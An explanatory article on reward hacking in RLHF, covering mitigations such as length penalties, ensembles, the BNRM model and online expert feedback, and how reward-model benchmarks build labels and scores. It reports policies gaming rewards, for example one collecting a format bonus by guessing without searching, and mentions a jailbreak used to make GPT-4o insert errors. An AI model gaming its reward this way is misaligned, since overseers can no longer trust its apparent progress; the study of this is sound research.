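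To counter the reward model's known preference for length, *Rufus-Air* lowers the scores of overlong answers, but only if the original score is positive. A deduction of the right size would cancel that preference, but the policy can still exploit a preference for a confident tone or attractive formatting. The developers did not run the final stage without the deduction or for different durations, so their results don't show how much the deduction or the choice of duration helped. They also tracked progress on held-out prompts using the same Skywork model that they trained against, and its score could keep rising even if the policy were exploiting it.

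*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that adding a length correction to DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model, did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. The correction did change the trade-off between drift and win rate.

Developers can completely remove an error they find in a reward if the reward is simple enough to rewrite, but a scalar reward model has no explicit rule they can delete. In the web-search stage of *Rufus-Air*, the reward at first included a bonus for giving a final answer in the required format. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so the developers deleted the bonus and required at least two successful tool uses for any positive reward.

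### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If the models make different mistakes, they will probably not overrate the same answers. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and answer B scores of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.9. B has the higher average, 2.3 to 2.0, because one model overrates it. A cautious developer can instead use the lowest score, which favours A by 1.8 to 0.9, or subtract from the average a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement.

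Neither rule helps if all three models make the same mistake, as they may if they learned from the same pairs. An ensemble removes many errors peculiar to one model but leaves shared errors, which a policy can still find with enough training. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Ensembles also take more compute, since the developer must train several models and run all of them on every answer. The gain can be small. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) averaged three 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The ensemble scored 65.2 on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for a single model. This tests the weakest form of the method, because the three models shared their data and base model, and averaging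 ignores disagreement among them.

### Building uncertainty into one model

Duan and colleagues try to get similar protection from a single model, called BNRM. An ordinary scalar reward model multiplies thousands of internal features by weights that can be positive or negative, then adds up the results. BNRM calculates its score from 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative:

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

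Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in the answer, and each Φ is that factor's weight across all answers. Training pushes most of these numbers towards zero, so a score should depend on a few strong patterns rather than many weak coincidences. The method is Bayesian because the model also learns a range of likely values for each number instead of a single value. This is meant to prevent overconfidence in patterns that the labels only weakly support.

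The 2-billion-parameter BNRM scored 72.5 on RewardBench, well above the ensemble trained on the same data. The method added only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for the ordinary model to 0.123 for BNRM. But accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, which is still worse than guessing.

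In a best-of-N test with a separate gold model, the ordinary reward model's choices got worse as N increased, while BNRM's stayed in line with the gold score. The test stopped at 405 samples, a KL divergence of about 5. Gao and colleagues had tested up to a KL divergence of about 10, so BNRM's choices may also get worse beyond the range tested here.

The results from policy training are less convincing. Duan and colleagues report that training against BNRM raised the average score on eight tests by 12.15 points for one policy and 6.57 for another, but the individual scores they list work out to gains of 7.5 and 0.2. About two-thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test. In a small blind comparison, two experts preferred the first policy's answers 51% of the time and those of the model before this training 31% of the time. The comparison did not include a policy trained against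 an ordinary reward model, so it does not show that BNRM is better to train against.

Exploitable errors can survive in BNRM. Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to interpret the factors with the largest weights, and it described one as a sign of poor answers, including needless refusals. The strongest example was the reply "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" to a question about how to blow up a balloon. Since no factor or weight can be negative, this factor raises the score of every answer in which it appears, when it should lower it. The increase is small, about 0.03 in the balloon example. BNRM makes such an error easier to find, but someone still has to correct it.

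### Correcting the reward model during training

The remedies so far use labels collected before training, when nobody knows which errors the policy will find. A developer can instead pause, have people judge the policy's latest answers, update the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the gold reward rises by:

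extra reward = β · d · ln k

With β at 0.2 and d at 5, four rounds add 1.39 to a gold reward of 3.39. Sixteen rounds add 2.77, so each fourfold increase in rounds adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. The extra reward comes from fewer failures on unfamiliar answers. The loss from random error remains.

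Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this kind of correction using written expert reviews. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment. A copy of each model served as its reward model. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human expert, writing reviews of answers and scoring them.

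Training each policy directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of this improvement other methods recovered and how many times fewer expert reviews they needed.

| How the reward model was updated | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8% | 39% |
| New rubric in its prompt | 35%, 50 times fewer | 35%, 30 times fewer |
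| Fine-tuning on fewer reviews | 80%, 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more reviews | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the rubric method, the expert model wrote grading instructions after seeing ten reviewed answers. Ye and Benton then trained the policy for 50 steps at a time and collected 100 new reviews after each block. If the expert's score had fallen by more than one standard deviation, they stopped and gathered feedback for a new rubric. They checked often because overoptimization was hard to reverse. Almost all the benefit came from the first rubric. For research plans, the method did no better than leaving the reward model unchanged.

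Fine-tuning worked much better. The reward model learned to reproduce the expert's reviews by training first on at least 3,000 of them and then on new reviews of the policy's current answers. Ye and Benton updated the reward model at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

The written reviews seem to have mattered. A scalar reward model trained only on the expert's scores for stories began to fail within 200 steps after every update, even though it had as much data as the version that recovered 100%. However, the scalar model also could not reason in writing before it gave a score, which may explain some of the difference. A reward model that learned from the written comments without the scores still recovered about 80%, using far fewer reviews.

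New expert feedback on the policy's current answers comes closest to removing exploitable errors, because the expert sees the answers that exploit them. But each correction is temporary. Agreement between the reward model and the expert jumped after an update and then fell again as the policy changed, so the developer has to keep collecting reviews.

The method also cannot correct the expert's own mistakes. In these experiments, the same Claude model wrote the reviews and measured the final improvement, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's biases would have counted as a complete success. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, so the exact savings could be quite different elsewhere.

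## How benchmark questions, answers and correct labels are made

Ye and Benton trained policies and collected new reviews of the results, which showed that their reward models had gone wrong. A benchmark can reveal errors before any policy is trained. Its developers collect prompts and answers, label which answers are better, and check whether a reward model's scores agree with those labels, called the ground truth. If a label is wrong, the benchmark penalizes a reward model that scores the answers correctly.

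### A proposal from 2023

In September 2023, the New England RLHF Hackers spent a day at Brown University working on open problems in RLHF. EleutherAI, a research group most of them contributed to, published their results. In one project, Alyssa Loo proposed a way to test reward models directly, because training a policy to evaluate each one was slow and expensive.

Loo argued that people disagree about what a reward model should favour but mostly agree that it should penalise harmful, unhelpful or untruthful text. Loo planned to train a separate classifier for each fault, then fit a statistical model relating the reward model's scores to the classifiers' scores. A good reward model's scores would fall as the faults increased. The fit would also show how heavily the reward model penalises one fault relative to another, such as untruthfulness relative to unhelpfulness.

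The first classifiers were too weak to use. Loo trained two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2 Small, on HH-RLHF, with chosen answers as one class and rejected answers as the other. The classifiers scored about 0.44 for harmfulness and 0.65 for helpfulness. If these are accuracies, as the post implies, the harmfulness classifier did worse than random guessing. The labels may be part of the reason, because both answers in a pair may be harmful, or neither.

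Better classifiers would still have needed their own correct labels. Later benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model gives the best of two or more answers the highest score, without using classifiers.

### Where the labels come from

Human votes are the most direct record of what people want, and they work for questions with no single right answer. But voters also reward length and polish, as they did in *DSArena*, and collecting more votes doesn't correct for a preference that most voters share.

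For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, a program can check the answer, and style has no effect on the label. But the program usually checks only the final result, so a model that guesses the right option after nonsensical reasoning still gets a "correct" label. These labels also can't show whether a reward model recognises a kind reply or a good story.

Developers can also deliberately add errors to a good answer, as in Code-Preference-Pairs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that such errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. An experiment by Malik and colleagues supports this objection. Reward models found false answers harder to detect when a model had written them by mistake than when it had been told to write them. A benchmark built from deliberate errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model will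 do in training.

The cheapest labels for open-ended questions come from language-model judges. Developers often use two judges and keep a label only if both agree. Suppose each judge correctly marks 90% of answers as accurate or inaccurate. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so only 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. Now suppose each judge is still right 90% of the time, but a shared misconception makes both wrong on 5% of answers. If their other errors are independent, 5.8% of the labels they agree on are wrong, mostly because of the misconception. A reward model with the same misconception scores higher because of it. Discarding disagreements also removes many of the hardest questions.

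*LegalRewardBench* (2026) criticises an earlier legal benchmark for using only language-model judges for its labels, and notes that the field still lacked a benchmark with labels verified by people.

### RewardBench and reused test sets

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models. They built most of its 2,985 pairs from existing test sets.

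| Part | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the prompt | Misses a detail, or rated slightly lower |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | Code with bugs, or a wrong solution |

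Reusing test sets was quick, but some pairs contain clues to which answer is labelled better. In the easiest chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, wrote the worse one. A reward model can get these right by recognising the style of a strong model. The 447 mathematics pairs have a similar flaw, because a person wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the wrong one.

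The first results suggest that the easy pairs were a weak test of reward models. FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 99.4% on Chat but only 65.1% on Chat Hard. Many of the Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a test set designed to fool language-model judges. The worse answer in these pairs often reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt.

### Controlling style in RM-Bench

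In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both answers for most prompts, to try to stop style from giving away the correct one. For chat questions, they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. People then checked that the original answer was accurate and that the altered one contained the error. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o several times and used an automatic check to find one right answer and one wrong one, so GPT-4o made these errors without being told to.

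Each answer also has three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these, the right answer is more elaborate in another three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the remaining three.

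In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66.

In the original 2024 tests, leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy when the wrong answer had the more attractive style, which is worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces more recent scores. Each column gives accuracy for one type of comparison.

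| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The second-generation Skywork model with 8 billion parameters is much harder to mislead than the earlier model with 27 billion, but its accuracy still falls by 22 points when the wrong answer is more elaborate than the correct one.

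RM-Bench does not control style completely. For the 284 of its 1,327 prompts that make dangerous requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. GPT-4o also made the short versions of answers by summarising longer ones, which could leave out the error that made an answer wrong.

### Votes and automatic checks in PPE

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with answers closer to those a reward model scores during training, without inserting errors into them or using language models as judges. It has one set of human votes and another of answers that can be checked for correctness.

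The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The researchers drew 50,000 votes, with 20 popular models equally represented. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then picked 16,038 of the remaining votes at random. These came from 6,120 people and covered more than 121 languages, although over half of the prompts were in English. The researchers favoured models trained with RLHF because they expected their answers to be harder to tell apart.

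The other set has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, or 81,760 in all. The prompts come from five established tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. For each of four models, the researchers took up to 500 prompts per test and sampled 32 answers to each prompt. A program marked each answer right or wrong.

They generally dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its 32 answers were correct, leaving prompts with 4 to 28 correct answers. This removes questions that are too easy and many that the model answered correctly only by luck. One model wrote all 32 answers to a prompt, so a reward model can't pick out the correct ones by detecting which came from a stronger model.

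Length doesn't show which answer is right either. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges answers by their length, picked the right answer from a pair only 46% of the time, and 31% on coding questions. The best reward model in the 2024 results, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%.

The votes cover open-ended requests but include voters' biases. The checked answers avoid those biases, but they cover only questions with a definite answer, and many models may have trained on the prompts, which had been public for some time.

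### Sets of several answers in RMB

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built *RMB* to cover many kinds of open-ended request without collecting thousands of human votes. They sorted more than 3,000 prompts from real users into 37 scenarios that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. They then collected answers from 14 language models, ranging from weak to strong.

GPT-4 supplied the labels. It first listed five features that a good answer to the prompt should have, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched them. The researchers formed more than 18,000 pairs of answers with different scores, but left out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more because these would be too easy.

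They used the same scores to build sets of answers with one winner and at least two lower-scoring losers. The reward model has to rank the winner above every loser, which is closer to what it does in best-of-N than choosing between two answers.

To check the labels, three people judged 200 pairs from RMB and RewardBench. They agreed with RMB's labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. For RewardBench, the figures were 74.8% and 89.1%. RewardBench's harmlessness pairs are simpler, since they pair a refusal with a harmful answer. RMB also includes pairs in which both replies are harmless but one is better. For example, a reply to a message about self-harm needs to be caring as well as safe.

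Using GPT-4 as the only judge may favour models with similar preferences. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, had the highest overall score in the original results. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different company, scored higher on helpfulness, so any such advantage was not enough to put GPT-4o first on every measure.

### Six domains in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unreleased user questions from the project that collected WildChat. They used classifiers and manual inspection to sort and filter the prompts, and checked that none overlapped with 20 widely used tests of language models. They started with about 3,000 good prompts and ended with 1,865. In every domain except Ties, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones.

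| Domain | Items | What makes an answer wrong | How the labels were checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks an explicit rule | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | A wrong solution | Majority vote, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | It complies when it should not | A language model with rubrics; people checked half |
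| Focus | 495 | It does not address the prompt | No check of each item |
| Ties | 102 | It is not one of several right answers | A person |

For the Factuality domain, the researchers collected ordinary answers and answers from models told to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o marked each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate of the four answers in each item. The researchers dropped the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. They kept both genuine and deliberate mistakes because using only genuine ones would have made the domain harder but much smaller.

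To test precise instruction following, the researchers added a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" to a user's prompt, and a program checked whether each answer obeyed it. An answer that breaks the rule may still be better in other ways, and then it is unclear which answer should win. The researchers reduced this problem by taking all four answers from the same model, so that they were similar in quality. They also dropped the strictest rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them made the answers much worse.

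User questions about mathematics come without an answer key, so the researchers sampled five solutions from each of several strong models and treated the most common final answer as correct. A small Llama model then marked which solutions matched it. Differences in rounding and units caused marking errors, so people checked all 183 items.

The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. GPT-4o judged the answers using a separate rubric for each category of request. The researchers left out categories where people disagree about what a model should do. Most recent models handled the remaining prompts correctly, so the researchers used older models, models with few safeguards, and jailbreaks to get enough wrong answers.

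The correct answer to every Safety item refuses the request, at least in part. A reward model that always favoured refusals could therefore score very highly in this domain. The original RewardBench could detect this fault because 250 of its safety pairs contain harmless questions that only sound dangerous.

To make wrong answers for Focus, a language model slightly rewrote each user's prompt, and other models answered the new version. These answers can be well written but miss what the user asked. The researchers checked that this method worked but did not check every item. If a rewritten prompt is too close to the original, its answer may also be a good answer to the original, and it will be mislabeled as wrong.

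The Ties questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many right answers. A good reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer and close to one another. The researchers wrote these items with help from AI models.

RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models, which helps to offset reward models' bias towards answers from their own model family. On 977 prompts, reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked answers from their own family higher than other reward models did. If one family had supplied most of the right answers, reward models built on it would have had an unfair advantage.

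### Labels that depend on the user

All these benchmarks give every pair a single correct label. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as RMB and RewardBench 2 do not measure whether a reward model captures different users' preferences. A beginner and an expert, for example, may want different answers to the same question.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bases its labels on what one particular user wants. Its questions about art, lifestyle and society come from an existing dataset that includes each user's history and a rubric of points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. Five annotators and a final checker reviewed 2,830 pairs and had the model rewrite the answers they found unsatisfactory.

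On a scale of 1 to 5, the annotators gave the better answers 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's rubric and the worse ones 1.4 to 1.5. The researchers aimed to make the answers equally good in other respects, and both scored well on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. But the worse answers averaged 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on these qualities, so a reward model could sometimes pick the better answer without any information about the user.

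In the main tests, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models neither the user's history nor the rubric. They left the history out because most reward models have not learned to use it and adding it made their judgements worse. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.9% on lifestyle questions. GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71% on the three topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 67% and 74%. Gemini had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

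Without any information about the user, a score above 50% has to come from differences in general quality or from wishes that many users share. Ma and colleagues attribute these scores mostly to shared wishes. The scores therefore do not measure how well a reward model adapts to a user it knows about. A stricter test would show a reward model the same two answers for two users with opposite tastes and check whether its choice changed. The dataset has only one question per user and does not include such reversals.

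### Disagreement between annotators

As with the InstructGPT labels, even a perfect reward model can't match every label when people disagree about a pair. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often people disagreed in two datasets that collected several judgements per item. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs when asked which answer was better overall. In HelpSteer2, 24% of answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness, and almost the same share did for correctness. Annotators disagreed less about harmlessness, agreeing completely on 87% of MultiPref pairs.

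Suppose people agree completely on half the pairs in a benchmark and split 60 to 40 on the rest, and each label is one person's vote. The best a reward model can do is to predict the majority view every time. Its highest expected accuracy is:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

A reward model that scores well above this has probably learned something about the particular test labels, not about people's preferences in general.

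Lambert and colleagues put the limit on reward model accuracy at 60% to 70% for older human test sets, including HH-RLHF. This is close to the rate at which two annotators agree, but a reward model can exceed that rate by predicting the majority's choice. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF, which gives a limit of about 76% under the formula applied earlier to the InstructGPT labellers.

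Benchmark developers can raise the limit by collecting more votes per pair. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the majority of five votes matches the majority view 68% of the time, and the limit in the example rises from 80% to 84%. Developers can also drop disputed pairs, but this removes the close calls on which reward models are most likely to differ. Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to pairs that two large language models judged consistently, but this did not make RMB better at predicting which reward models would choose good answers in best-of-N.

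RewardBench 2 and PPE's checkable questions mostly avoid the problem because their labels record whether an answer is correct. No reward model can get a perfect score on PPE's human votes unless it has seen the labels. The highest achievable score is hard to calculate exactly because each pair of answers has only one vote.

### Contamination

A benchmark also becomes less useful if its questions or labels get into a reward model's training data, which is called contamination. The reward model may then rely on having seen a pair in training instead of judging it. This can happen by accident, since developers build training sets from the same public sources as benchmarks.

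In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) describes a first-generation Skywork reward model that had topped RewardBench, but some of its training data turned out to overlap with the test. The developers released a second version of the data without any examples that shared a run of more than seven words with RewardBench. This kind of filter misses paraphrased questions and multiple-choice questions with reordered options.

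Zhilin Wang suspected that Skywork-Reward-V2 had a similar problem, because it made large gains on every benchmark and its training data was not public. The test used 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, which all ask the model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, so removing the instruction and the repeated letters should make little difference unless a reward model has learned something about this format.

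| Skywork reward model | Fall | Original questions | Without repeated letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2-40M (built on Llama 3.1 8B) | 13.6 | 80.5 | 66.9 |
| V2 (built on Llama 3.1 8B) | 4.6 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| V2 (built on Qwen3 8B) | 5.9 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| v0.2 (built on Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.8 | 59.7 | 53.9 |

All the models did worse, but V2-40M, which trained on about 14 million more pairs than the ordinary V2, fell much further and lost its lead over that model. This suggests that the extra data made the model depend on the format, but, as Zhilin Wang acknowledges, it does not prove that the data contained the test questions. The sample is also small, since the falls for the two Llama V2 models amount to about 21 and 7 questions. Contamination is unlikely to explain all of Skywork-Reward-V2's success, because one of its 8-billion-parameter models also trained better policies than an earlier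 Skywork model did.

Developers can overfit to a popular test even without leaked questions, if they keep choosing whatever raises their score on it. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which the team had not tuned to the first version. The team suggests that some developers had adapted their models to that version.

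Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) also warn in *reWordBench* that progress on standard benchmarks may be partly due to overfitting. They test for this by systematically altering the inputs, much as Zhilin Wang did with the repeated letters.

New questions prevent models from training on a benchmark's contents for a while. RewardBench 2 started with mostly unseen prompts, but its developers published them with the answers, so later reward models may have trained on them. Frick and colleagues can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena whenever the old ones leak. Zhilin Wang proposes keeping some test data private and marking on leaderboards which developers publish their training data. Private data is harder to exploit, but outsiders can't check its labels for mistakes.

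### Scores in late 2026

*Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, compares a selection of models on five of the main benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored highest on all five, but Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists higher scores for models outside the comparison.

| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Highest score on Wizwand |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 92.1 |
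| PPE, human votes | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 75.1 | – |
| RMB | 81.2 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 93.3 |

The highest scores on PPE's human votes, RMB and RM-Bench all belong to V2-40M, which lost 13.6 points when Zhilin Wang removed the repeated letters, so they may overstate how well it would do on new questions. The highest overall score on RewardBench 2, 92.1, is hard to reconcile with the best score Wizwand lists for precise instruction following, 57.5. A model with that score would need to average 99 in the other five domains to reach 92.1, so the two figures probably come from different sets of results.

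The RMB scores in *Diffusion Reward Models* are not all comparable. The column is for pairs only, but GPT-4o's score of 73.8 matches its overall score in the original RMB paper, and that overall score includes the harder sets of several answers. GPT-4o scored about 81 on pairs alone. The new diffusion model's 78.0 seems to cover only pairs, so its apparent lead over GPT-4o probably comes from mixing the two measures.

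The results that Malik and colleagues published in 2025 are now out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash led RewardBench 2 at the time with 77.2, and no model in their main table scored above 55.3 on precise instruction following. The 2026 comparison is also partly out of date, because the general language models it includes, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both came out in 2024. Its scores are a guide to specialised open reward models, but they don't show how well the strongest language models of late 2026 would do as judges.

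## How a reward model's outputs are turned into a benchmark score

A reward model can get very different scores on the same questions under different scoring rules, since each rule detects some faults and misses others. On RMB's harmlessness questions, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76.4% of the time when it compared two answers, but 51.8% of the time when it had to rank one answer above several others.

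### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

Benchmarks also need a rule for ties. Frick and colleagues leave out votes in which the person declared a tie. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) counts half an error when either the reward model or the ground truth, but not both, ties two answers.

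### Choosing one answer from four

In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model gets a point only if it scores the one right answer above all three wrong ones. A model that scores at random gets 25%. It is tempting to multiply three 50% chances and get 12.5%, but the comparisons are not independent, because the same right answer takes part in all of them. If it has beaten one wrong answer, its random score is probably high, so its chance of beating the second is two-thirds. If it beats that one too, its chance against the third is three-quarters:

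1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

This measure is usually stricter than pairwise accuracy. Suppose each prompt has three comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, and two reward models both get 80% of all comparisons correct. The first gets all three wrong on a fifth of the prompts and none wrong on the others, so it still scores 80%. The second never gets more than one wrong per prompt, so its errors affect 60% of the prompts and it scores 40%. The second model is much worse for best-of-N, where a single overrated answer can be selected instead of the right one.

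Zhou and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing rule for RMB's sets of answers. Scores on these sets averaged about 18 percentage points lower than scores on pairs and varied more between models.

### Searching through 32 answers

PPE's best-of-K curves show how well a reward model picks correct answers as the number of candidates grows. For each K from 1 to 32, Frick and colleagues calculate how often the highest-scoring of K randomly drawn answers is correct. They compare this with a perfect scorer, which picks a correct answer whenever the sample contains one.

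Suppose 8 of the 32 answers to a prompt are right, and a reward model ranks one wrong answer first, then the 8 right answers, then the other 23 wrong ones.

| Answers drawn (K) | Perfect scorer | Scorer with one overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% |
| 8 | 93% | 70% |
| 16 | over 99% | 50% |
| 32 | 100% | 0% |

The flawed scorer improves at first, then fails more often as the sample becomes more likely to include the overrated answer. Its pairwise accuracy is still 96%, because it correctly ranks 184 of the 192 pairs of right and wrong answers.

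Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers. The maximum is the best result at any K, and the end score is the result at K = 32. A large drop from the maximum to the end score is a sign of overoptimization, and many reward models showed this drop on coding questions in the original tests. The third number is the average squared gap between the score of the chosen answer and that of the best one available. For right-or-wrong answers, this is how often the reward model picks a wrong answer even though the sample contains a right one.

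PPE also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. PPE rescales each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, then plots the share of right answers above each cut-off in that range against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC uses the whole range of scores, so it detects weak separation well but a single bad outlier poorly. The flawed scorer in the table has an AUC of 0.96 on that prompt.

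### Calibration

Calibration tests whether a reward model's probabilities, such as those from the Bradley-Terry formula, are accurate. A model that is 80% confident, for instance, should be right 80% of the time. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Frick and colleagues use the Brier score to check how confidently a reward model's choices rank one language model above another. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. A 90% prediction adds a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the score heavily penalizes confident errors.

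Another measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *SCOPE* (2026) uses ten groups and weights each group's gap by its size. If a judge is 90% confident on half the pairs but right on 80% of them, and is 60% confident and 60% right on the rest, the error is 5%. A judge with a low error isn't necessarily useful, since one that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

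Peng and colleagues used half of the RM-Bench pairs with matching styles to fit the formula that converts WildReward's score gaps into probabilities. They measured an error below 3% for the adjusted probabilities. Accuracy rose to 87% when they kept only the pairs with a gap of at least 0.2, which were roughly 50% of the total. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests reward models that give a range for each score, and treats a choice as confident only if the two answers' ranges do not overlap. This separates confident mistakes from uncertain ones, which ordinary accuracy counts equally.

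### Rankings of language models

PPE also records which language models wrote the two answers in each vote, so a reward model's choices across all the votes can be used to rank the 20 language models. Frick and colleagues compare this ranking with the one from human votes using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

This measure can differ sharply from accuracy. The table compares an early Skywork reward model with the baseline that judges answers by length, on votes about non-English prompts.

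| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 58.4% | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 58.0% | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The Skywork model and the length rule are almost equally accurate on single votes, but only the Skywork model ranks the language models well. Its errors are probably spread fairly evenly across all 20 models and largely cancel out, while the length rule always favours the same wordy models. Rank correlation can therefore detect a consistent bias towards particular models. It can also make a reward model look better than it is, because a policy in training is scored on each answer, before thousands of errors can average out.

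### The Ties score

A reward model can fail on RewardBench 2's Ties questions by scoring one correct answer too far above the others. If it scores "red" far above other correct answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", a policy trained with it may learn to output only "red".

Malik and colleagues combine two tests into a weighted score. The first is whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones:

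lowest right − highest wrong > highest right − lowest right

Here are three invented reward models' scores for the seven colours and for wrong answers such as "brown".

| Right answers | Highest wrong answer | All right answers ahead? | Gap larger than spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 5.0 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes (2.0 against 1.0) |
| 4.0 to 7.0 | 2.0 | Yes | No (2.0 against 3.0) |
| 4.0 to 5.0 | 4.5 | No | No |

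The second model never scores a wrong answer above a correct one, so it would get full marks on an accuracy test. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten changes neither result, so the test can fairly compare reward models that use different scales.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its developers could have asked, so part of any score is luck. For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about:

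1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

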